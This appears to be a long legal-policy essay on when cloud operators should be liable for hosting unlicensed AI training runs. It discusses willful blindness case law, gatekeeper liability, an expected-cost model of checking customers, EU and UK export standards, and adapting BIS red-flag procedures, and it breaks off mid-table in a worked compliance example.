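A cloud operator may be certain that some of its customers are training without licences but not know which ones. Courts have often faced this situation with online intermediaries and have generally required knowledge of the specific violation.

In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), eBay knew that many sellers on its auction site were offering counterfeit Tiffany jewellery. A federal appeal court in New York held that this general knowledge did not make eBay liable for trademark infringement, because eBay removed the listings that Tiffany reported and did not know which of the others were fake. But the court added that a company with reason to suspect infringement may not deliberately avoid learning which listings infringe.

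Two years later, in Viacom v. YouTube, the same court interpreted a copyright law that protects websites unless they know of infringing material or are aware of facts that make it apparent. The court held that both conditions concern specific clips. YouTube's staff had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material, but that estimate did not settle whether YouTube met either condition. Willful blindness could count as knowledge, but only if YouTube had deliberately avoided learning of specific infringements. When the case went back to the trial judge, he found no such blindness and ruled for YouTube.

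These cases help a large cloud company with thousands of small accounts, but they help less with the biggest jobs. A video site hosts millions of clips, so it can learn little about any one of them from a general estimate of infringement, and a copyrighted clip may be there with permission. Only a few of a cloud operator's customers at any time will be renting enough chips to need a training licence. If it has three such customers and good reason to think that two are unlicensed, its general awareness is already close to awareness of a high probability that each one is unlicensed, and it could find out by calling all three.

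Copyright law has since moved away from knowledge altogether. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, compared with hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its users' infringement.

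Seven Supreme Court justices held that a provider is liable for contributory copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the opinion seems to reject the older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution established liability.

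Willful blindness cannot rescue a claim of this kind, because it establishes only knowledge and the claim requires more. Rented chips have many lawful uses, and the Cox majority was reluctant to extend liability for other people's wrongs where Congress had not done so expressly. If a licensing law applied only to the developer and left the operator's liability to the courts, Cox suggests that they would often find none. The law can instead make it an offence to host a training run while knowing that it is unlicensed, in which case willful blindness could establish the required knowledge. The export rules already restrict support for certain activities in much the same way.

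The other two justices reached the same result with reasoning more relevant to cloud operators. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have allowed a claim that Cox aided and abetted the infringement, but found no proof that it meant to help. She relied on Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the plaintiffs accused social media companies of assisting a terrorist attack by hosting and recommending Islamic State's posts. The Court rejected that claim because the companies gave the posts no special treatment and were only distantly connected to the attack. In 2025 the Court likewise rejected Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers, which no doubt knew that some dealers were supplying drug cartels but, according to the allegations, did not know which ones.

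Sotomayor thought Cox had a similar gap in its knowledge. A notice identified an internet connection, but the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were regional ISPs with thousands of users of their own.

An operator that rents 4,000 chips to one company has no such gap, because it knows exactly who the customer is. It doesn't know what the job is or whether it is licensed, but it can ask about both. The comparison with the regional providers works better when the customer resells the chips to others. A large rental can also be less passive than hosting a post, since the operator may rebuild part of its network for the customer and send engineers to keep the run going. That service is probably not "special treatment" in the sense of Taamneh if all large customers get it, but it would be if staff provided it to help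 one customer finish before a regulator noticed.

### Ignorance that the operator creates

In his Jewell dissent, Kennedy mentioned a classic example of willful blindness, the innkeeper who arranges never to enter the back room where he believes guests are gambling. A cloud operator can similarly arrange not to see what its customers are doing, and can often give a good reason for it.

In the best-known case about technology of this kind, In re Aimster (2003), a file-sharing service argued that it could not know which songs its users were copying because it encrypted their exchanges. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court in Chicago, answered that a company does not escape liability by using encryption to shield itself from knowledge of unlawful use. He did not condemn encryption in general, and acknowledged that privacy has social value. Aimster's difficulty was that its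 tutorial used copyrighted music as its examples of what to share, and that it produced no evidence that anyone used the service lawfully. After Cox, the tutorial would probably matter more than the encryption, because it is evidence that Aimster encouraged infringement. Posner's reasoning about knowledge is still useful wherever a law makes liability depend on knowledge.

Confidential computing is the nearest equivalent in the cloud. The processor encrypts the customer's data while it is in use and holds the keys in hardware that the operator's staff cannot reach. Hospitals and banks have obvious reasons to want this, as do AI developers who fear theft of their models. The operator still knows how many chips the customer has, how long they have been running and how much power they draw, and can usually measure the traffic between them. It can also find out whether the customer has a licence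 without reading the training data.

Timing often shows whether such a measure is meant to protect privacy or to avoid knowledge. A company that introduced confidential computing for all its customers in 2024 could not have been trying to avoid learning about a run that nobody had planned yet, unless it designed the service for customers of that sort. Switching one customer to it the day after an engineer raised a concern looks more like avoidance. Deleting usage logs after thirty days to save money or comply with privacy law is innocent if the rule applies to everyone and predates any suspicion. An operator that shortens the period for one account, or lets routine deletion continue after somebody has asked what that account is doing, is much closer to Pentalpha. Deleting the logs may not hide much anyway, because operators generally keep invoices for years, and those show the total chip-hours.

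Motive is harder to establish, and companies often have several at once. The instruction in Jewell covered only ignorance that resulted "solely and entirely" from a wish to avoid the truth, and an operator with a genuine privacy policy could always dispute that this was its only motive. The Ninth Circuit's current instruction is easier for prosecutors to satisfy because it requires deliberate avoidance but does not mention the reason for it. Motive remains important as evidence. Emails proposing a new encryption service support the operator if they discuss hospital customers and security audits, but not if they discuss what the company will be able to tell regulators.

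The alternatives an operator passed over may be the best guide, because assessing them does not require knowing what anyone was thinking. Protecting a customer's data is a reason not to inspect it, but not a reason to avoid asking for a licence number, which reveals nothing about the model's design and would be visible to anyone in a public register, if one existed. An instruction to sales staff not to ask about licences is therefore very hard to defend. An instruction not to ask about a model's architecture is easier to defend, since the answer could be a trade secret and staff can do their job without it. BIS also warns exporters against self-blinding, but the distinction does not depend on that warning.

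### Four cloud cases

Suppose a law forbids operators from hosting a training run they know is unlicensed. In each of the following cases, the customer needs a licence but has none.

An operator has offered confidential computing to all its customers for years. A biotechnology company rents 3,000 chips with it, ticks a box saying that its work needs no licence, and trains a large general-purpose model, and nobody at the operator thinks about the job again. This is ignorance under both Global-Tech and the EAR definition, because nobody at the operator believed that an unlicensed run was probable. A better reviewer might have compared the chip-hours with the ticked box, but failing to do so would suggest negligence rather than willful blindness.

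At a second operator, a new customer explains that it is leaving a competitor because "they started asking for licence numbers". The sales director wants the contract and is fairly sure the remark means that the customer has no licence. She removes the licence question from its order form and tells her team to discuss the project only by phone. This is willful blindness under Global-Tech, because she believed it highly probable that the customer was unlicensed and took two deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The export definition would also cover her, and some juries would find that she actually knew.

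A third operator notices that a job is about to pass the threshold and asks for the licence. The customer sends a letter from its lawyer claiming an exemption for academic research. No such exemption exists, and the account manager has never heard of it, but the letterhead impresses her and she believes the letter. She is not willfully blind, because she asked and sincerely believed the answer. A jury might doubt her sincerity if the customer was obviously not a university, since the more absurd a belief is, the harder it is to accept that anyone held it. But if the jurors accept that she believed the letter, they cannot treat her carelessness as knowledge.

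The choice of definition matters most for the last operator. An analyst reports that a customer has been running 4,000 chips as a single cluster for eighty days, that its engineers keep asking for help with saving copies of a half-trained model, and that it is "almost certainly" over the threshold without a licence. Her manager reads the report, agrees with it and files it. He doesn't delete anything, mislead anyone or tell her to stop looking, and the run finishes ten days later. Under the EAR definition this is knowledge, because he consciously disregarded facts he knew and was aware of what they probably meant. Under Global-Tech the prosecutor would have to argue that filing the report was a deliberate action to avoid learning the truth, and the manager's lawyer would reply that the manager took no action.

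## Choosing the standard of fault

A manager who files away an analyst's warning and lets the training run finish has knowledge under the export definition, but perhaps not under the Supreme Court's test. A legislature that introduced licences for AI training could choose either definition or go well beyond both. Its choice would affect how hard operators try to find out what their customers are doing. But it would first need to justify holding operators responsible for their customers' offences.

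### When a supplier should police its customers

The standard theory comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. His *Gatekeepers* (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. A typical gatekeeper is an accountant who could decline to work on a client's fraudulent accounts. Kraakman thought this liability would succeed only if penalties on wrongdoers were too weak to deter them, gatekeepers lacked sufficient reasons of their own to refuse, refusal reliably prevented the misconduct, and the law could get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

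Cloud operators meet these conditions unevenly. A large domestic developer has assets to seize and a reputation to lose, so the threat of a fine may deter it without the operator's help. A shell company created for one training run has neither, and by the time a regulator finds it, the finished model may be on a server abroad. The operator has little commercial reason to turn away a shell company that pays on time.

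It is less certain that a refusal would stop the training, because the customer can try a competitor. Kraakman (1998) wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that gatekeeping against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. Few companies can rent out thousands of networked chips, which limits the customer's options, but the customer needs only one careless operator, possibly in a country without a licensing law.

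The cost of detection depends on what the law requires operators to detect. Asking customers for a licence number is cheap, but inspecting their code would be expensive and intrusive.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, which is difficult if not impossible to prove. Nobody has proved this for cloud operators, and nobody could before a licensing law exists. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of firms that the law enlists to police others, notes that such firms have to reserve a contractual right to inspect their business partners, and that a badly designed system can give them a large amount of unaccountable power. These objections are much stronger against a duty to inspect workloads than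 against a duty to ask very large customers for a licence.

### What it costs to check and what it costs to ignore

An invented example shows how the standard of fault affects an operator's decision. Suppose the operator in the opening case charges about $3.50 per chip-hour and so earns $30 million from renting out 4,000 chips for ninety days. It notices a red flag before signing. A proper check would cost $0.2 million in staff time and outside advice, and would always reveal whether the customer has the required licence. If the check shows that the customer has no licence, the operator refuses the contract and loses the $30 million. If the operator ignores the flag and the customer is unlicensed, there is a 50 per cent chance that the regulator finds out and imposes a $100 million penalty.

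Let q be the probability that the customer is unlicensed. Ignoring the flag has an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 × q, or 50q, in millions of dollars. Checking costs 0.2 + 30q, because the operator always pays for the check and loses the contract with probability q. Checking is therefore cheaper when 20q exceeds 0.2, or when q is above 1 per cent. An operator that cares only about money would check even a customer that is very probably licensed.

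More generally, the threshold for q is the cost of the check divided by the difference between the expected penalty and the value of the contract. This threshold is very sensitive to that difference.

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | The operator checks once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 50% | $100 million | about 0.3% |
| $100 million | 50% | $50 million | 1% |
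| $100 million | 40% | $40 million | 2% |
| $100 million | 31% | $31 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 30% | $30 million | never |
| $60 million | 50% | $30 million | never |
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | never |

The incentive to check barely changes between a 50 and a 40 per cent chance of detection, then falls sharply as the expected penalty approaches the value of the contract. At $30 million or less, the operator never gains by checking. In the last row, it would profit from hosting a customer it knew had no licence. No standard of fault can fix that, because the expected penalty is less than the contract is worth.

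The $30 million probably overstates what a refusal costs. An operator that turns a customer away saves electricity, and if chips are scarce it can rent them to somebody else. If a refusal cost only $3 million, even the penalty in the last row would lead the operator to check once q exceeded about 3 per cent. A law that works during a chip shortage could therefore fail when operators have idle chips.

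### From actual knowledge to strict liability

The calculation assumed that the operator is liable whenever it ignores the flag and the customer turns out to be unlicensed. Most standards of fault impose liability in fewer cases.

A legislature that cares most about confidentiality could require actual knowledge. Operators would never be penalised for guessing wrong, and customers would not have to explain their research to a supplier. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch 2024), the policy researcher Tim Fist asked whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud company, often a direct competitor, tracking the models it develops. But under this rule an operator faces no penalty for ignoring the flag, while checking costs $0.2 million and may lose it the contract. The operator therefore never checks, even if it thinks the customer is 90 per cent likely to be unlicensed. The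 government could give operators actual knowledge by telling them which customers lack licences, but then it would have to find those customers itself.

Adding willful blindness removes the most blatant way of exploiting that rule. Courts know the doctrine, and it does not affect honest operators. But it applies only when an operator's suspicion is already strong, because the Global-Tech test requires belief in a high probability as well as deliberate avoidance. If courts treated 70 per cent as a high probability, the operator in the example could safely ignore a customer it thought 60 per cent likely to be unlicensed. If it were fully liable, checking would be worthwhile from a probability of 1 per cent. The operator can also limit its own suspicions to some extent, since one that collects little information will seldom reach 70 per cent.

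A duty to inquire into listed red flags starts earlier. Once the regulator publishes the list, operators know what the law expects, and an enforcer can prove a breach by showing that a flag was present and the operator's file contains no inquiry. But dishonest customers can read the list too, and an inquiry may produce only what they choose to disclose. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected operators to rely on customers' own reports for sensitive details such as how they test their models for safety.

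If a fine for skipping the inquiry is the only sanction, it can also lead the operator to check customers who are probably innocent and leave suspicious ones alone, because checking them might lose their business. Suppose the fine is $5 million and auditors catch one skipped inquiry in five, so that skipping has an expected cost of $1 million. Checking still costs 0.2 + 30q (in millions of dollars), which is less than $1 million only while q is below about 2.7 per cent. Adding the original liability for hosting unlicensed training solves this, because skipping the inquiry then costs 1 + 50q, which is more than 0.2 + 30q for every value of q.

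A negligence standard covers warning signs that nobody thought to list, and the House's Remote Access Security Act would adopt this standard if its word "negligent" applied to operators. It also rewards monitoring, because an operator that has taken reasonable steps has a defence. But nobody yet knows what a reasonable operator does about unlicensed training, since the offence doesn't exist. Courts would set the standard with hindsight in early cases. Meanwhile, cautious operators might refuse unfamiliar customers or flood the regulator with reports, as banks have done.

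Under strict liability, the operator gains nothing by staying ignorant. It must also treat the damage its customers may do as a business cost, so it will raise prices for risky work or do less of it. Kraakman considered this the main advantage of strict liability over negligence, under which a careful company pays nothing for the harm that still occurs.

His survey also explains how strict liability can discourage a company from looking for misconduct. He credits the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen with the point that monitoring helps a company prevent misconduct but also produces evidence against the company when prevention fails. The survey deals mainly with employers and their staff, but an operator's records of a customer could have the same effect.

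To extend the example, suppose the check misses one unlicensed customer in five because some forged licences are very good. Under a negligence rule that accepts the check as a defence, checking costs 0.2 + 24q, and the operator checks once q exceeds about 0.8 per cent. Under strict liability, the operator still risks the penalty for the customers it missed, so checking costs 0.2 + 34q and the threshold rises to 1.25 per cent. If the check also leaves a file that raises the chance of detection for those customers from 50 to 90 per cent, the strict-liability threshold becomes 2.5 per cent. These differences are small, but they would grow if the initial chance of detection were lower. Higher prices and stricter contract terms would also affect honest customers. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, list both among the things that can change when online platforms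 face stricter liability for their users' conduct.

Kraakman's survey describes several compromises. A legislature can keep strict liability but bar enforcers from using what a company's own monitoring turned up, or reduce the penalty for companies that monitored properly. The second approach resembles the US sentencing guidelines for corporate crime. It would suit cloud operators better than the first, because their billing records are often the best evidence that an unlicensed run took place.

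### A presumption borrowed from chip foundries

A rebuttable presumption keeps the same standard of fault but shifts part of the burden of proof to the operator. For example, a law could presume that an operator knew about an unlicensed run once the enforcer showed that the run exceeded the threshold and had no licence. The operator could rebut the presumption with evidence of what it asked the customer and how the customer answered. This is often fairer than it sounds, because the operator holds those records.

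US export controls have taken a related approach to chip foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Like a cloud operator, a foundry carries out a customer's instructions without necessarily knowing what the result is for. Some designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and purpose to foundries, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

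Under that rule, the law firm WSGR explains, foundries and chip-packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made with "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced technology is a controlled AI chip that needs an export licence for every destination. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer has a status that BIS recognises as trustworthy, or if the foundry itself or a BIS-approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that the rule was still in effect.

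The rule presumes something about the chip, not about the foundry's state of mind. The closest equivalent for cloud operators would be a presumption that any job using 4,000 networked chips for ninety days is a training run above the threshold. That would fill the biggest gap in the operator's evidence, which is whether a job is training at all. A company running a chatbot could overcome the presumption by getting the regulator's approval in advance, and the operator would only have to look up the company's approval status.

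Such a system depends on the regulator approving companies quickly. Under the foundry rule, some designers count as "authorized" while they apply to become "approved". According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, designers would keep that temporary status after 13 April 2026 only if they had applied. On 7 April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December. If a cloud presumption led to a similar backlog, lawful companies would have to wait for computing power. The presumption would also be of limited use in criminal cases, at least in the United States, where a prosecutor must prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt and a jury instruction may not shift that burden to the defendant.

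### "Informed", "aware" and "grounds for suspecting"

European export law uses several standards of fault and attaches a different duty to each. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) mostly controls listed goods, software and technology. Article 4 extends the controls to unlisted items that could be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. The UK inherited an earlier version of this article when it left the EU and supplements it with *The Export Control Order 2008*.

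| Wording | EU, Article 4 | UK |
|---|---|---|
| "Informed" by the authorities that items are or may be intended for a forbidden use | The exporter needs authorisation | The exporter needs authorisation. For most exports to military, police or intelligence users in embargoed countries, this is the only trigger in the Order |
| "Aware" that items are intended for such a use | The exporter must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs authorisation | The exporter must notify the government. Some transfers of software and technology for WMD need a licence at once |
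| "Grounds for suspecting" that items are or may be intended for such a use | Each member state may decide to require authorisation | For WMD, no export without a licence unless all reasonable enquiries satisfy the exporter that the use is innocent |

Neither system was written for unlicensed AI training, and renting out chips is not obviously an export under either, but their drafting is still useful. Under the EU rule, an exporter that becomes aware of a forbidden use must tell the authorities and let them decide whether the transaction is lawful. A licensing law could treat operators the same way. A manager who received a report that a run was "almost certainly" unlicensed would then have to notify the authorities instead of just filing the report.

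The EU's standard of awareness is high. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) state that being aware implies "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, and that the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. The guidelines concern surveillance technology, but they note that Article 4 uses the same term. They add that exporters must still take steps to learn enough to assess the risk. This duty fits awkwardly with the positive knowledge standard, because an exporter that makes no inquiries has failed in its duty but may still lack the knowledge that triggers notification.

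Companies saw this difficulty while the guidelines were being drafted. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked for examples of the documents and reasonable steps that would establish or rule out awareness. It also wanted to limit exporters' responsibility to checks made at the time of export. That limit makes sense for a shipment of equipment, but not for a ninety-day rental, because the operator keeps learning more during the rental and can still end it.

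"Grounds for suspecting" is a lower standard, and on its natural reading an exporter can meet it without suspecting anything. According to *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a May 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, fifteen EU member states have adopted this standard under Article 4, Belgium has adopted it in part, and eleven have not adopted it. Germany, France and the Netherlands are among the eleven, while Ireland is among the fifteen. If a licensing law left the same choice to member states, an operator with data centres in Frankfurt and Dublin could face two standards for the same customer.

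The UK's export rule for weapons of mass destruction comes closest to a red-flag duty, because an exporter that becomes suspicious must stop the transaction until it has asked questions and received a satisfactory answer. That duty doesn't apply to exports for military end users, where the exporter may wait for the government to inform it. A legislature could similarly require cloud operators to make inquiries only for the largest training runs and rely on government notices for smaller ones.

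### Different standards for prison, fines and ending the rental

A licensing law can use different standards of fault for different consequences. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which protects hosting companies from liability for what their users store, does this. A host generally keeps its protection until it has actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. Against a claim for damages, it also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. In either case, it can keep its protection by acting quickly once it has that knowledge or awareness. A protected host may still have to obey an order to end an infringement.

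The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. A host does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith, which partly answers Arlen's objection. It is unclear how far these provisions would apply to a training run, which is a computation and not just stored information. Asking every customer above a size threshold for a licence number would probably not amount to general monitoring, though scanning every customer's workload for signs of training might.

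The case for a high standard of fault is strongest for criminal punishment. The Heritage Foundation, writing about fraud, pointed out that criminal penalties are severe by design and can over-deter honest people when prosecutors and courts make mistakes. An account manager who could go to prison for negligence would have every reason to refuse an unusual customer and would bear none of the harm if the refusal was wrong. Knowledge, including willful blindness, is a more sensible minimum than negligence.

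This argument is weaker for companies than for their staff. A company cannot be imprisoned, and Kraakman found only a weak case for distinguishing corporate criminal from civil liability. For a company, the size of the penalty may matter more than whether the law calls it criminal. A legislature could therefore require knowledge before punishing an individual and still fine the company for ignoring a listed red flag or failing to take reasonable care. The example suggests using both kinds of civil liability, since a fine for skipping inquiries is easy to enforce but gives the operator no reason to investigate its most suspicious customers.

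A regulator should be able to end the rental even if the operator is not at fault. The aim is to stop an unlicensed training run, and the operator's innocence is no reason to let it finish. But most of the burden falls on the customer, who may lose weeks of work if the regulator is wrong. The relevant evidence is therefore about the customer's training and licence, not what the operator believed.

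Under such a law, no employee of the operator in the opening case would face prison unless an email or a witness showed that the employee had believed the run was probably unlicensed. The company might still have to pay a fine for accepting "research and product development" as a full explanation from a new customer renting 4,000 chips. If anyone had looked for the licence on the tenth day, the operator would have had to stop the run with eighty days left.

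## Working through a red flag

If regulators can fine an operator for ignoring a red flag, the operator needs to know what response the regulators would accept. No law prescribes one for unlicensed training. The nearest model is BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, a procedure for exporters that dates from 1996. A cloud operator could follow most of it, but its last step, consulting the government, may conflict with US privacy law.

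### The procedure for exporters

The procedure explains how companies should act where the export rules depend on what they know. BIS states that it does not change or interpret the rules themselves. Its main steps are:

1. **Look for red flags.** The company considers any abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be going to an improper use, user or destination.
2. **Inquire if there are any.** It must then check the suspicious circumstances and ask about the end use, the end user or the final destination.
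3. **Do not self-blind.** It must not cut off information that would normally reach it, for instance by having sales staff tell customers not to discuss what the product is for.
4. **Reassess.** It decides whether the answers explain or justify the red flag.
5. **Proceed, refrain or consult BIS.** It may go ahead if they do. If they don't, it should either drop the transaction or send BIS all the relevant information, for example in a licence application, and wait.

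A company that goes ahead despite an unexplained red flag risks a finding that it had "knowledge" of the violation. The ban on self-blinding applies throughout, and BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor.

BIS also warns that one employee's knowledge can count as the company's. Companies need a way for junior staff to report what they notice to senior staff, who can then assess it, and failing to set one up can be a form of self-blinding. In a cloud company, the first person to notice something odd may well be a support engineer who doesn't know about training licences.

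The procedure assumes that the goods can wait in a warehouse while the company asks questions. An operator can treat a new order the same way and withhold access to the chips until it has an answer. But some warning signs appear only after the customer has started work, and BIS does not say how long a service may continue during an inquiry.

### When there is no duty to ask

An exporter that has received no red flags "should be able to proceed" on the information it has. In the January 2026 text, BIS stated that such an exporter has "no affirmative duty" to inquire, verify or "go behind" what the customer says. If nothing about a customer seemed odd, an operator could therefore accept a plausible and specific statement of purpose, and would not have to audit every tenant in case one was lying.

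The operator in the opening case could not safely rely on this rule. The purpose stated on the order form was too vague for the operator to tell whether the order fitted the customer's business, and an order that doesn't fit is one of BIS's standard red flags.

The rule has an exception for any "express requirement in the EAR", and BIS has since added such a requirement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November interim rule, requires data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. They must look into ownership even when there is no red flag.

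The rule applies to some operators as well as to the companies that sell them chips. If an overseas data centre starts providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in those countries after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a licence. A centre that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November to obtain one, or it may face future export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

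Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100 chips. The 4,000 chips in the opening case are about five times that. The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had materially narrowed the old exemption for remote access but not entirely overturned it. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It also amended Part 732, so a compliance officer should check the current text of the procedure.

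### Which red flags suit a rental

By January 2026 the supplement listed 29 examples of red flags. Many of the older ones apply to rentals with little change, such as a customer having almost no business background or offering cash when buyers would normally need financing. Others would mislead an operator. BIS is suspicious of customers who decline routine installation and training, but a skilled AI developer may prefer to use its own engineers.

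Two later examples concern companies that reappear under a new name. In one, a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a blacklisted company. In the other, a new customer wants something the supplier designed for a former customer that is now blacklisted. An operator could similarly watch for a new company run by the engineers of a developer that had been refused a training licence.

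Red flag 28 applied to cloud operators that helped train certain advanced models for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside a list of exempt countries. Because model weights are easy to send abroad, BIS thought the operator might end up aiding an illegal export. The operator was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule abolished the control on model weights that this flag depended on, so the flag no longer applies.

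BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued alongside the policy statement on AI training, added eleven red flags for companies that sell AI chips. About half of these red flags are also useful to companies that rent out chips.

| Red flag for a chip seller | Use to a cloud operator |
|---|---|
| 1. The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began | Weak, because many honest AI companies are younger than that |
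| 2. The customer's chip imports rose significantly after October 2022 | Weak, because demand for AI chips rose everywhere |
| 3. The customer gives only a home address, and the order is too large for personal use | Useful for checking the account holder |
| 4. The customer has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from its other versions | Useful as it stands |
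| 5. The installation address is unknown, or the customer won't say where it or its parent has its headquarters | The part about headquarters is useful. The operator already knows where the chips are |
| 6. The named recipient is a business with no need for many chips, such as a freight forwarder | Mostly for shipped goods, though an unlikely account holder should raise the same question |
| 7. The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a blacklisted party | Useful as it stands |
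| 8. The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Useful as it stands |
| 9. The buyer's address is in a country to which chip exports need a licence | Relevant to export control, but not to whether a training run has a licence |
| 10. The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips | For shipped goods only, because the operator runs the data centre |
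| 11. The customer rents out computing power itself and cannot confirm that its users are not based in China | Useful when a customer resells the operator's chips |

The useful flags mostly help an operator find customers who hide their identity. An operator relying on them would miss a well-known American developer that has a good website but trained a model without a licence. To catch that developer, the operator would need other signs, such as workload patterns, or would have to ask every very large customer for a licence number. The last flag would be easy to adapt, since an operator could be equally wary of a reseller that cannot say whether its own users hold training licences.

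BIS also recommended seven checks. Three apply to rentals unchanged: when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its business fits the order. Two more need rewording. A chip seller should warn customers that the chips need a licence for certain destinations, and obtain a signed certificate naming the parties and the intended use. An operator would instead warn customers that large training runs need a licence, and have them certify whether they plan to train a model, how large the run will be and which licence covers it.

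The last two checks concern somebody else's data centre. The seller should get written confirmation that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers, preferably backed by a visit or an independent audit. It should also look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more. A cloud operator already knows these things about its own building, but it could apply extra scrutiny to customers above a certain size. Ten megawatts would be too high a threshold for a single customer, since the 4,000 chips in the opening case would draw only about 5 or 6 megawatts, including cooling.

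The guidance ends with a list of information to collect, including a business licence from each new customer, the headquarters of its parent company, and a signature with a name and telephone number. BIS suggests looking for inconsistencies, such as a telephone number from the wrong country, and notes that a customer's unwillingness to confirm something in writing may be a red flag. Most of this takes a few minutes per customer, but tracing who owns the customer can take much longer.

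### The ownership red flag

In September 2025 BIS tried to settle when a blacklisted company's subsidiaries face the same restrictions. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains that the affiliates rule extended the Entity List and the Military End-User List to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. Liability was strict, so an exporter that honestly misjudged a customer's ownership could still be in breach.

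The rule also introduced red flag 29. An exporter that knows a foreign party to a transaction has a listed owner must find out how large the owner's stake is. If it can't, it must obtain any licence that the owner's listing would require. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* points out that "reason to know" about such an owner is enough. An exporter that learns one listed company owns 30 per cent of a customer must still check for others, because a second listed company might own another 25 per cent and take the total over the threshold.

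Red flag 29 is not in force. After trade talks with China, the US government suspended the whole rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The law firm Blank Rome says that until then, the restrictions generally apply only to the listed companies. BIS still expects an exporter that deals with an unlisted subsidiary to look for signs that the goods will end up with the parent.

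Compliance may be difficult if the rule returns. Parker Poe (2026), another law firm, reported in August that no commercial screening tool could add up stakes held by companies on different lists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. An exporter that could not obtain this data would have to seek a licence or give up the sale.

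A training licence could use a similar rule for computing power. If an operator knew that a customer was training a model but not how large the run would be, it would have to find out the total, including any part run on other operators' chips. Customers could then no longer stay below the threshold by splitting a run between operators. The operator would face the same problem of missing data, because it cannot see its competitors' bills and would depend on what the customer told it.

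### One case, from alert to decision

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP and forbids operators from knowingly hosting an unlicensed one. This time the operator in the opening case asks what "research and product development" means before it signs. The customer says it will use the 4,000 chips to run a chatbot, which is inference and needs no licence. It provides a business licence, names its owners and signs a certificate repeating its answers. The answers are specific and consistent, so the operator goes ahead.

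On day 20, one of the customer's engineers asks the support desk for help restarting "the training run" after a network fault. The customer has volunteered this information without anyone inspecting its data. The information contradicts the certificate, so the support engineer opens an alert. The alert goes to a compliance officer rather than the account manager, whose bonus depends on the contract.

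The officer first works out how much time is left. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they perform about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. They have done about 2.7 × 10^24 so far and would pass the threshold on day 73. The service can therefore continue while the officer makes a short inquiry. If the alert had come on day 70, the officer could reasonably have asked the customer to pause the job until it replied. During the inquiry, the officer stops the routine deletion of the account's logs and blocks any extension of the contract.

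On day 21 the officer writes to the director who signed the certificate and gives her a week to answer four questions:

- Is the company training a model?
- How much computation will the run need in total, including any on other operators' chips?
- What is the licence number, or why is no licence necessary?
- Why did the certificate mention only a chatbot?

The customer can answer all four questions without revealing its data or the design of its model. Before the reply arrives, the officer decides what evidence would be good enough.

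| Evidence | What it would settle |
|---|---|
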